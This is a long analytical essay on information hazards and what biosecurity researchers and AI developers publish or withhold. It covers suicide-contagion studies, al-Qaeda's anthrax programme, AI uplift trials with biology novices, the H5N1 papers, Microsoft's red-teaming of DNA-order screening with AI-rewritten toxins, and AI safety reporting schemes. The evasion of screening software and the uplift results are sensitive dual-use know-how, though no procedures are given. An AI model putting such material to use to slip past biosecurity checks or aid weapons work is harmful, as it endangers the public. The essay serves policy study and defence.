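Coverage of celebrity suicides is the best-measured example of something like Bostrom's attention hazard. Readers already know that suicide happens, so if the coverage affects them, it does so mostly by drawing their attention to it. Disclosing a software flaw is different because it gives attackers new information.

A 2020 meta-analysis pooled 20 studies that compared suicide rates before and after media reports. In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the reports said how the celebrity had died, suicides by the same method rose by 30% (95% confidence interval 18% to 44%). The typical study followed the population for about a month. Pooling the five studies of general reporting about suicide showed practically no change in suicide rates.

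These studies are observational, and a celebrity's death and its coverage happen together, so some of the increase might come from grief, which people would feel however they heard the news. In *Responsible communication on suicide in the media is essential* (The BMJ, 2020), the researchers stressed that the pooled studies differed greatly and that people still needed to separate the helpful aspects of stories about suicide from the harmful ones. The 13% average may therefore be a poor guide to any particular newspaper or audience.

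Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the common argument that repeating a public fact can do no harm. They also give editors an alternative to silence, which is to report that someone has died but leave out how. The two percentages don't show how many deaths this would prevent, because one covers all suicides and the other only those by the same means. But readers would lose almost nothing they need, and anyone could still ask whether a hospital or an employer failed the person who died.

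### Al-Qaeda's reading list

People who worry about attention hazards in biology often cite a message that the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote in April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, who ran al-Qaeda's military committee. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found it on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American invasion, and described it in the Atlantic Monthly in 2004. The seller claimed that the computers came from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message at length in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri wrote that although biological weapons were extremely dangerous, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", because its enemies kept voicing concern about how easily people could make them.

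Pita and Gunaratna think he may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then the US defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. If they are right, Cohen's warning to Americans also drew the attention of the people he feared might use anthrax.

The warnings probably did not create al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction, though they may have turned it towards biology. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, traced the interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Al-Qaeda also had a committee for such weapons in the structure it formalised in the early 1990s, years before Cohen's broadcast. Al-Zawahiri was also trying to win over a colleague, and mentioning their enemies' fear of the weapons would have helped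 him do that whether or not it had given him the idea.

Al-Zawahiri used the open literature. He had read a book on the subject and listed others, along with articles from scientific journals. But he told Atif that finding a specialist would be quicker, safer and cheaper than working alone. The programme had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, could not get the materials he needed and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His replacement had only a bachelor's degree and had to abandon his laboratory when American forces arrived in 2001. He later asked a scientist in Indonesia for help, but the scientist refused.

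The message is therefore decent evidence that public warnings can influence what a terrorist group tries to do, but not that the warnings caused any deaths. The programme was still serious, since a US commission concluded in 2005 that it had got further than intelligence agencies had estimated.

### Are written instructions the bottleneck?

Al-Zawahiri's preference for a specialist fits the research of the biological weapons scholars Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. They argue that a lack of written instructions seldom limits a weapons programme. Much of the work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skills that people learn through practice or from colleagues and cannot easily put into words. A surgeon cannot pass on her skill by publishing a description of an operation. If laboratory work is similar, a dangerous paper helps an amateur less than readers might fear.

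The historical record broadly supports them. Pita and Gunaratna point out that Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and equipment, and legal protection as a religious organisation, but its attempted biological attack in 1993 still failed. Even the American and Soviet state programmes, with large teams of specialists, had to give up some lines of research. But these failures had several causes. Aum Shinrikyo had obtained a harmless strain, and al-Qaeda was short of money. It is hard to tell from such cases how much a lack of tacit knowledge contributed, or whether it would have stopped a better-funded group with the right materials.

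Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, reject the idea that tacit knowledge is a reliable barrier. They point to people who did complex technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his attack in 2011. They also review efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens, and argue that scientists can convey these tasks in text. They list what they call "elements of success" in weapons development and report that three AI models released in 2024 could describe these elements accurately in words.

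The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can succeed at something difficult. It is weaker evidence about biology, because organisms, unlike explosives, have to be kept alive, and because a collection of successes leaves out everyone who tried and gave up. The tests of AI models have a similar gap, because they don't settle the disputed question of whether an accurate description of a procedure is enough for a beginner to carry it out.

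### Two studies of novices with AI

The obvious way to settle this is to give beginners the information and see what they can do. Two teams did so to measure *uplift*, the extra success that a tool or a piece of information gives someone attempting a task. Each team gave some participants a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and compared them with a group that could use the internet but no AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested participants in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested theirs on computers in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

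| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Five hands-on tasks in an equipped laboratory, using non-pathogenic materials | Eight sets of biology questions and programming problems |
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 57 novices: 10 from subjects such as English and philosophy, 47 from science and engineering |
| Comparison | Random assignment to AI plus internet or to internet alone | The 10 alternated between having AI and not; each of the 47 worked under one condition |
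| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main result | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it completed the core sequence | Accuracy of over 17% with AI and about 5% without it |
| Estimated effect | Success 1.42 times as likely on a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62) | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

Three core laboratory tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without. That is too few completions to show that AI does not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

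They therefore pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It gave the estimate of 1.42 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped. The interval runs from a moderate handicap to a gain of more than two and a half times, so it excludes a very large average effect but not one large enough to worry people. The finer measurements mostly favoured AI. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage in the AI group than in the other group. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers had arranged for the models to run without safety filters, so filters can't explain the modest results.

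Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often as those without it, and still got most of their answers wrong. They did better with AI on seven of the eight sets of problems, including a test of practical virology, where they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. With AI, they also outscored human experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

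This study has its own weaknesses. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice work, some participants had experience evaluating language models, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Zhang and colleagues also emphasize that 89.6% of participants with AI did not report trouble with the models' safeguards. That is worrying, but a lack of complaints is not a test of the safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues call their own result a potential attention hazard, since it tells people with bad intentions that AI could make up for their lack of training. They published it anyway because they decided that hiding it "would obscure a rapidly changing risk landscape" and hold back the people who write rules and control access. They gave only aggregate results and left out any instructions. Their decision seems reasonable, because a government needs measurements to justify acting, while anyone with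 a chatbot can find out that it answers biology questions. Hong and colleagues left the decision to an advisory board, which assessed the risks of publishing and gave permission. Its members included Vogel and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that helped pay for the trial.

### Why both studies can be right

Finishing laboratory work takes more than finding the right answer. Suppose a novice needs both a sound plan and the skill to carry it out, and only 8% of novices have the skill. If AI raises the share with a sound plan from 60% to 90%, the share who finish rises from 4.8% to 7.2%. Researchers who counted finished projects among 153 people would probably not detect that increase, even though testing the plans would show a big improvement.

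The internet group in the laboratory also had eight weeks to look things up. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates. So AI seems to have saved time on a search that the internet group eventually completed too. The only set of problems on which Zhang and colleagues found no gain from AI was one for which they had given everyone the key scientific paper. People scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. This also suggests that AI adds little once people have the information, which makes sense, although an accidental omission from the instructions makes the result less reliable.

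The trial also bears on the dispute over tacit knowledge, though its results don't fully support either side. Growing cells relies on technique that students normally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it with no teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A skill that is hard to write down may still be easy to film, so tacit knowledge can spread through publication. However, hardly anyone completed the core sequence. One obstacle was assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. That is a failure of explicit information, which Brent and McKelvey say AI can supply, and better models could correct it.

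Both comparison groups had the internet, so the studies measure what AI adds to information that is already public, not what would happen if a scientist published a new dangerous finding. The laboratory study does provide evidence about publication itself, because five of the 76 beginners in its internet group got through the core sequence using public sources alone. They had a stocked laboratory, simplified tasks and a legal reason to be there, and Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that these beginners could have set up such a project by themselves. The researchers also warn against treating the trial as a worst case. The AI models in both studies date from 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones.

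### How far the evidence carries from one field to another

The software figures are the most precise, but they are also the hardest to apply to other fields. Attackers can copy code perfectly at no cost and use it against millions of identical machines, so attacks can multiply quickly after disclosure. Someone who reads a biology paper has to repeat the work by hand. Anyone who quotes these figures in an argument about pathogens assumes that the two fields have the same offence-defence balance.

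The suicide studies and al-Zawahiri's message both suggest that publicity can make people consider something they could already have known about, but the size of the effect on suicide doesn't carry over to biological weapons. The suicide figures come from whole populations, in which many people may be vulnerable at any moment and need no training to act. Few people want to make a biological weapon, and most of them would fail. A 13% increase in the number who consider it might lead to no attacks, or it might include the one group able to carry one out, and nobody could detect such a change in the statistics.

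Averages are also less useful in biology. A trial with 153 volunteers can estimate how much AI helps a typical beginner, but the risk may depend on a few unusually able and persistent people, such as those in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Brent and McKelvey complain that safety assessments overlook how AI can help people who are already skilled. Both 2026 studies recruited novices and so left this group out. A trial with trained biologists would be more informative about the danger, but its results would be harder to publish.

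None of this research traces a biological attack to a scientific publication. That is only slightly reassuring, because such attacks are rare and investigators seldom learn what the attackers had read. The al-Qaeda files, for example, came to light because a reporter happened to buy computers that contained them. An editor considering a paper on a dangerous virus therefore has no known probability of harm to rely on.

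## How does biosecurity research decide what to publish?

In late 2011, *Science* and *Nature* each had to decide whether to publish a paper on the bird flu virus H5N1. The paper at *Science* came from Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and the one at *Nature* came from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 is very dangerous to the few people who catch it, but scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread between mammals. Both groups had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how influenza might spread in people. Health officials needed to know that this was possible, but the papers also explained how to do it.

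The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on dual-use research. The board changed its mind within four months and published its reasons.

### The bird flu papers

In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. In Bostrom's terms, the board was willing to release an idea hazard to contain a data hazard.

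The plan also needed a way to get the missing details to people who could use them, such as officials who monitor influenza in birds and pigs. Nobody had a working system for this kind of managed access, and the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) says that setting one up raised complex questions, many of them legal. Deciding who qualified would also have been politically difficult, because the people with a legitimate need to know included researchers and health officials all over the world. Board members worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect them, and would become less willing to cooperate against influenza.

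In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting on the two studies, where the authors clarified what they had done and experts discussed unpublished data. The authors then revised their papers. The board met again in private on 29 and 30 March. It heard from the authors, influenza experts, journal editors and security experts, and received a classified briefing. Members then voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

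The board's rule favours publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant risk in the near term, or unless the danger is so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority thought the revised papers met this standard because the data seemed to show that the altered viruses were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so an attacker could not use the work immediately. They also thought the benefits were larger than they had realised in December, because new field data suggested that knowing about particular mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains and decide which vaccines to stockpile.

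The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did describe such a virus, one that spread between ferrets and seemed as harmful as the strain it came from. They worried less about Kawaoka's, which used less virulent strains. They also doubted the benefits. The virus might evolve differently in nature, so officials watching for the laboratory's mutations could miss the ones that mattered. And surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread, whatever officials knew about its genes.

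Much of this disagreement was about facts. Experiments can show whether an altered virus is as lethal as its parent, and more scientists could have helped settle this if they had seen the data, but the board was deciding whether to let them see it.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge why the board reversed itself and recommended publication. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka credited a better understanding of what the work meant for public health. That may be right, but the papers had also changed, and the board had seen unpublished field data and classified security information. The members couldn't show all of the evidence that had persuaded them, so anyone who suspected that they had simply given in to pressure from scientists couldn't rule it out.

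Under a voting rule that gave every member a veto, the board would have blocked Fouchier's paper. In the model of the unilateralist's curse described earlier, a board of 18 people with vetoes would block a useful finding about 96% of the time. The real members were not independent of one another, so the true figure would be lower.

The US health secretary accepted the recommendations on 20 April 2012, according to the NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*, and both journals had published by the end of June. The board expected more worrying papers to follow soon. It urged the government to quickly build a secure way to share sensitive findings with the people who needed them.

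### Testing the checks on DNA orders

*Science* did not publish a study with such an arrangement until thirteen years later. Microsoft researchers led the study, and the company's *When AI Meets Biology* describes its publication as the first time, to Microsoft's knowledge, that a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

The study concerned companies that make DNA to order. A scientist who wants to study a protein sends the company a genetic sequence and receives a vial of DNA some days later. Many companies first screen the order with software that looks for genes from known toxins and pathogens.

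In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this check. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used such tools to rewrite the toxin ricin, much as one might paraphrase a sentence, and the rewritten versions got past the screening software. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they worked with the leaders of two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, so this was red-teaming with the owners' consent.

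That October, Horvitz took a written account of the work to a workshop on AI and protein design. He recalls in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, held up the paper and told him he probably didn't want to distribute it. The team then took roughly the approach Midnight Blue had taken with police radios, working in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and publishing only after most of the affected companies had a fix.

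In the meantime, the team had to decide whom to tell. It reasoned that it could tell anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since that person was already so close to the answer. This is the rediscovery argument on a small scale. It makes sense for colleagues whom the team had other reasons to trust, but it would be a bad rule for strangers, because skill is not evidence of good intentions.

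The full study covered about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The software recognised nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the rewritten ones. The trade-press article *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reported that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants before the repair, and that in some tests no version of ricin set off an alarm.

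Two average detection rates have been reported for the period after the repair. Ticong gives 72%. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives 97%, but only for variants that computer measures suggested were more likely to keep working. The second figure matters more for safety, because a toxin that no longer works is harmless, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of those computer measures. The 23% is for a single tool, so subtracting it from either average would not give the size of the improvement.

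Nobody made any of these proteins, so nobody knows how many would be toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, praised the project in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, but pointed to this gap. He thought laboratory work would be an important check but hard to carry out, because treaties against biological weapons might forbid it.

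Researchers have since made some progress by testing harmless proteins instead. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cite that work as evidence that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both functions and evades detection by the repaired software. They also gave the software a harder test, in which two of the four products did well unchanged and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. The researchers still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. Ticong notes that some companies still don't screen their orders, and repairing the software doesn't help with those.

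### Getting the study into print

Horvitz's team asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts what it should publish. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to withhold more. Twist Bioscience's *DNA synthesis screening*, a set of slides about the project, says that the least risk-tolerant reviewers often have the most influence in such reviews, because authors keep removing material until everyone is satisfied. In effect, this gives every reviewer a veto, which the NSABB's members did not have.

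The slides suggest that reviewers should say how hard a piece of information is to find: whether anyone could get it with a trivial web search, whether it would take an hour, whether a reader could work it out from three published papers, or whether only a few experts know it. This seems useful because reviewers who disagree about whether a sentence is "dangerous" may have no way to settle the question, but they can check a claim that the information takes an hour to find.

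*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, because he had kept it vague to stop the wrong people from doing so. An earlier team, whose AI model had proposed thousands of possible nerve agents, had published a warning and kept the chemical structures to itself. Horvitz's team instead gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that decides who may see it.

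Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The data and code are divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to critical software, so an applicant may receive only part of the material. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what they receive. The terms provide for releasing material once the risk has subsided, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's team also provided an endowment to fund the arrangement indefinitely. Most of these provisions answer practical questions that the NSABB left open in 2012, though they were easier to settle for a company acting privately on one paper than they would have been for negotiators representing a government.

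James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told WBHM that his company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and that the number of people really trying to misuse DNA "may be very close to zero". If he is right, full publication would probably have reached nobody who wanted to misuse it. But his count covers only orders that looked suspicious, and the study was about orders that don't. A very small number of attackers could also do a great deal of damage, so the count alone can't show whether this much care was necessary.

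### What an outside critic can check

Access through IBBIS is better for critics than redaction alone, because a sceptic with suitable credentials can rerun the analysis. Without access, a critic can still read how the team designed the test, see the overall results and argue about whether the computer measures were a sensible guide to toxicity. But she can't see which variants escaped detection, or judge whether the withheld files are as dangerous as the team believes. If IBBIS grants her access, the agreement she signs may still stop her from publishing the details that would prove her point. Microsoft's account mentions no appeal for people the committee turns down.

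A critic who wants to show that the study is wrong has to ask permission from IBBIS, which helped to write it. Its authors included Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS and employees of Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Microsoft's team funded the access scheme with an endowment paid in advance, which probably leaves IBBIS freer than a grant that Microsoft could decline to renew. None of this suggests that anyone has behaved badly, and the people who understand this software best tend to work for the companies that make or use it.

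In the 2026 follow-up, Wittmann and colleagues refer to the four software providers only by number, a smaller omission that raises the same doubt as the police radios. Naming the weakest would tell an attacker which one to target, but it would also embarrass the provider. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, and a DNA company choosing software can't learn from the paper which product to avoid.

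Some useful criticism needs no dangerous detail. In May 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of the 38 DNA companies they tested had been willing to fill orders that should have raised an alarm. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, replied that the study was misleading. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the consortium said the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its members had screened the orders and the customers correctly. Anyone can weigh that reply, because it concerns who placed the orders and what the companies knew about them. A team can publish these facts while withholding its sequences.

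### How practitioners weigh a finding

Lewis and colleagues, who use the H5N1 papers as one of their examples, recommend trying to anticipate a hazard before doing the research. The NSABB agreed, and complained that a finished manuscript is a bad place to start assessing hazards. Before an experiment, a scientist can choose a safer design or a harmless substitute, so nobody has to suppress an existing result. This works less well for surprising results, which are often the most interesting.

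Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give more detailed guidance in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They ask who might receive the information and what it would add. It might give a malicious person a new idea, or the missing details of an idea they already had. They worry about ideas because biosecurity researchers, who probably outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated, are likely to think of threats that the terrorists would have missed.

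Biosecurity researchers worry about careless people as well as terrorists. In 1997 a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the government refused to approve it for pest control, and the authorities believe farmers smuggled it in and released it. The farmers meant no harm to people, but they put their own judgement above the regulator's.

The guide adds that harmless information can become dangerous later. When scientists published the smallpox genome, the technology to build a virus from a sequence did not exist, but advances in DNA synthesis have since made that decision look less safe. An author therefore has to guess what other people will be able to do in ten or twenty years, which is hard. Choosing the audience can help, because telling one key researcher sometimes brings nearly all the benefit of publication, as it more or less did when Horvitz and Wittmann first approached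 the two DNA companies.

Crawford and colleagues think their own community neglects the risks of secrecy, and they spend about as much effort on these as on the risks of disclosure. People who don't know about a threat can't prepare for it. If a laboratory keeps quiet about a strain of bacteria that tends to escape, other laboratories may handle the same strain carelessly. Politicians are also unlikely to pay for defences against a danger that nobody will describe to them.

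Secrecy can also let dangerous work continue. In the early 1970s Janet Mertz, a graduate student, told other students that her laboratory might do a genetic experiment involving a tumour virus. Word reached the biologist Robert Pollack, who raised the danger with her supervisor, Paul Berg. Until then the laboratory had not fully thought through the risks, and no formal review had caught the problem. If Mertz had been under orders to keep quiet, Pollack would not have raised his objection.

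Many of the guide's other examples are invented, so they show how secrecy could do harm but not how often it does. Following the guide carefully will lead a researcher to consider more possibilities, including that "info hazard" has become a way to end conversations, but she still has to decide for herself how to weigh its two lists against each other.

Access controls also slow research, which may matter most in an emergency. Researchers have proposed sorting biological data into security levels, and Carter, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, proposes a similar system for software. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) calls both ideas compelling but suggests that data levels might have restricted much of the early research on the new coronavirus, when scientists around the world were trying to understand it within weeks. Waiting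 a month for a committee to review an application would hardly matter for the DNA-screening study, where the repairs were already in place, but during an outbreak the delay could lead to deaths. These systems therefore need a way to lift restrictions quickly.

### What US rules require

The US government regulates dual-use research mainly through funding. It launched an early version of its rules on 29 March 2012, while the NSABB was reconsidering the H5N1 papers. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that the policy made federal agencies review the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. The board welcomed the policy because agencies would look at projects long before anyone submitted a paper. It also asked for guidance on *gain-of-function* experiments, which give an organism a new or stronger ability, such as spreading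 in a new host.

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. It also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement. In the meantime, scientists had to work out whether their experiments met the order's definition, using its text and notices from agencies such as the National Institutes of Health.

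The order also called for a public source of information about such research, including projects that officials had stopped, with exceptions for national security and intellectual property. This could help outside critics a good deal, because they wouldn't need to see a project's methods to ask why it had gone ahead. It would help less if officials used the exceptions widely.

The same order told the science office to revise or replace the government's 2024 framework for screening DNA orders within 90 days. The earlier White House policy would have made screening a condition of federal research funding. In July 2026 Wittmann and colleagues were still measuring software against the 2024 framework, which suggests that they had no newer federal standard. Rules tied to federal research money would probably not have covered Horvitz's first experiment, which he and Wittmann ran on computers at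 a private company. It was up to them whether to tell the DNA suppliers.

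## What do AI developers publish and withhold from safety testing?

AI companies are about as free as Horvitz and Wittmann were to decide what to publish. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network, and choose how much to tell the public, within legal limits that a later section covers. Most of what they publish appears in *model reports*, also called system cards, released with new models. Model reports don't need a journal editor's approval, so nobody can send one back for being too vague, as *Science* did with Horvitz's submission.

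### GPT-2

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, made the best-known early attempt to hold back an AI model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could turn a headline into a fairly coherent article with invented statistics and quotations. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model and its training data. The Verge reported that OpenAI feared people would use the full model to write misleading news stories and to automate spam and abuse. Many AI researchers, who normally shared their models and data, objected.

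Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology and a director of machine-learning research at Nvidia at the time, argued that OpenAI was keeping the model from the wrong people, because most academics couldn't afford the computing power to rebuild it, while a government that wanted to automate its propaganda easily could. Other researchers added that outsiders needed the model to find its faults and develop countermeasures. Anandkumar was probably right about governments, but spammers have less money, so Shevlane and Dafoe's point about less capable attackers applies to them. The two students at Brown who built their own version showed that academics weren't completely shut out.

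Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. People who spread fake news mostly copy and paste from other stories, so they rarely need better prose. Spam filters also check things like the sender's internet address and recent activity, which a text generator doesn't change. He complained that OpenAI had called the model dangerous without spending enough time proving that it was.

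Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI, replied that the laboratory had consulted outside experts and was considering inviting more people to test the model. He also pointed out that OpenAI could not undo a release. But he conceded that it had been talking partly about more powerful future systems, and should have made the distinction clearer. Expecting dangerous models later is a reason to practise holding models back, but it doesn't show that this one was dangerous.

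The critics also disliked the publicity. OpenAI had briefed reporters in advance, and one headline described an AI so powerful that its makers had to lock it up for the good of humanity. Brundage said that OpenAI had told journalists about the model's limitations and hoped they would notice its mistakes. Still, calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its abilities, even if the developer doesn't intend that.

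OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Rao would have predicted that result, but it doesn't settle who was right. The delay may have given people time to prepare, and spammers who use a text generator have no reason to tell anyone.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Since then the companies have written some shared guidance. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association that helped pay for Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, issued a short brief called *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The brief sorts information from tests of what AI models can do in biology by who should see it. In the table, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions.

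| Who should see it | What they should normally see | What they may see, depending on the results |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The research question; the scientific field; an outline of the methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; the background of any human participants; the study's limitations | Which models the testers used; example tasks; how they analysed the results; the main findings |
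| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers | Detailed methods | Full accounts of who might misuse a model and how; detailed interpretation of the results; techniques for improving the model's performance in the test |
| Those responsible for the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a particular model |

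Developers would therefore tell the public roughly how well a model did and how risky they think it is, both with and without safeguards. They would also publish a sample question, leaving out the virus's name if necessary. They would not publish an exploitable weakness until someone had fixed it, though they might share it more widely after the fix or after a set period such as 12 months.

The Forum's experts disagreed about whether developers should publish the techniques that testers use to get better performance out of a model, such as giving it extra tools. Many favored publication, because a low score means little if the testers hardly tried to raise it. The Forum found no consensus for publication and therefore put the techniques in the second tier, so disagreement led to secrecy, much as it does when every reviewer has a veto.

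The Forum's scheme also favors withholding, since it recommends sharing information more widely only when there is high confidence that this will not create an information or attention hazard. The NSABB's rule for the bird flu papers, by contrast, put the burden of proof on those who wanted to withhold. Under Bostrom's broad definition, hardly any interesting finding about biological weapons is free of hazard, so a developer that applied the Forum's test literally would publish very little. In practice, how much a company publishes depends heavily on how strictly it reads the test. The Forum describes its recommendations as general, not absolute.

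The Forum lets developers keep a method within trusted networks because it is too sensitive or because it is proprietary, and it lists commercial concerns among the reasons for keeping training data private. Companies are entitled to trade secrets, but a reader who learns only that a detail belongs in a restricted tier can't tell whether it was withheld for safety or for commercial reasons. The same problem came up with Volkswagen's car keys.

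#### When the result decides what to publish

The Forum considers it good practice to name the models in a study. But if the results show that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks, it advises against publishing this. (Elsewhere in the brief it favours naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside experts can help to fix it, and the two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile.)

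This is sensible for a single report, but it can distort the public record. Suppose companies run 100 tests and find a serious weakness in 20. They withhold those 20 results, and they also leave 24 of the other 80 unpublished because they are busy or don't want to help competitors. The public then sees 56 reports, all reassuring, although one test in five found a problem. A reader could calculate that an unpublished test has a 45% chance of having found a weakness (20 out of 44), but only if she knew that the test had taken place. Developers could help her by announcing every test before they run it, but an unpublished result would then give attackers a clue that there was a weakness to look for.

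Some experts told the Forum that developers should be more open when they claim "inability", meaning that a model is safe because it lacks some dangerous ability. If the claim is true, attackers can learn little about the model from the evidence. Outsiders need that evidence to check whether the testers tried hard enough to find the ability. The company also benefits if people believe the claim. This is probably the best idea in the brief, though the Forum reports it without adopting it.

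Developers may now have fewer occasions to make such claims. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several added safeguards to new models because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Such a company has to argue that its safeguards work but has good reason not to publish exactly how they work.

The brief draws on the thinking of the Forum's member firms. Announcements in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list these as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and later Amazon and Meta. These firms know the subject as well as anyone, and they consulted outside experts. But they were also deciding how much evidence the public should get about their own products, and they would benefit from looser rules. The Forum promised regular review, but none of the briefs it had issued by the end of July 2026 included a new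 version of the tiers.

### STREAM and its attestation rule

In August 2025, a group mostly from research organisations proposed more demanding rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that a model report should include about chemical and biological benchmarks. The group consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. Two members of the group work for SecureBio, a nonprofit that designs some of the tests the companies use.

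Their questions cover the threat a test is meant to measure, how its designers wrote and graded it, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, how well the model did, how well people did on the same test, and what the developer concluded. Each item earns a full point, half a point or nothing. Only information in the model report counts, so readers don't have to search other papers.

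One item covers which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. In the sample answer, an imaginary developer tests a model on laboratory troubleshooting, where science undergraduates score 60%. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has that skill, and would call for more tests. The developer set the threshold before running the test. A company that sets it afterward could see a score of 58% and then decide that 60% was the level to worry about.

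STREAM measures how well a company reports its tests, not the quality of the tests. A company could get full marks for clearly describing a useless test or a dangerous model. This limit is deliberate, since readers can only spot a useless test if the company describes it properly.

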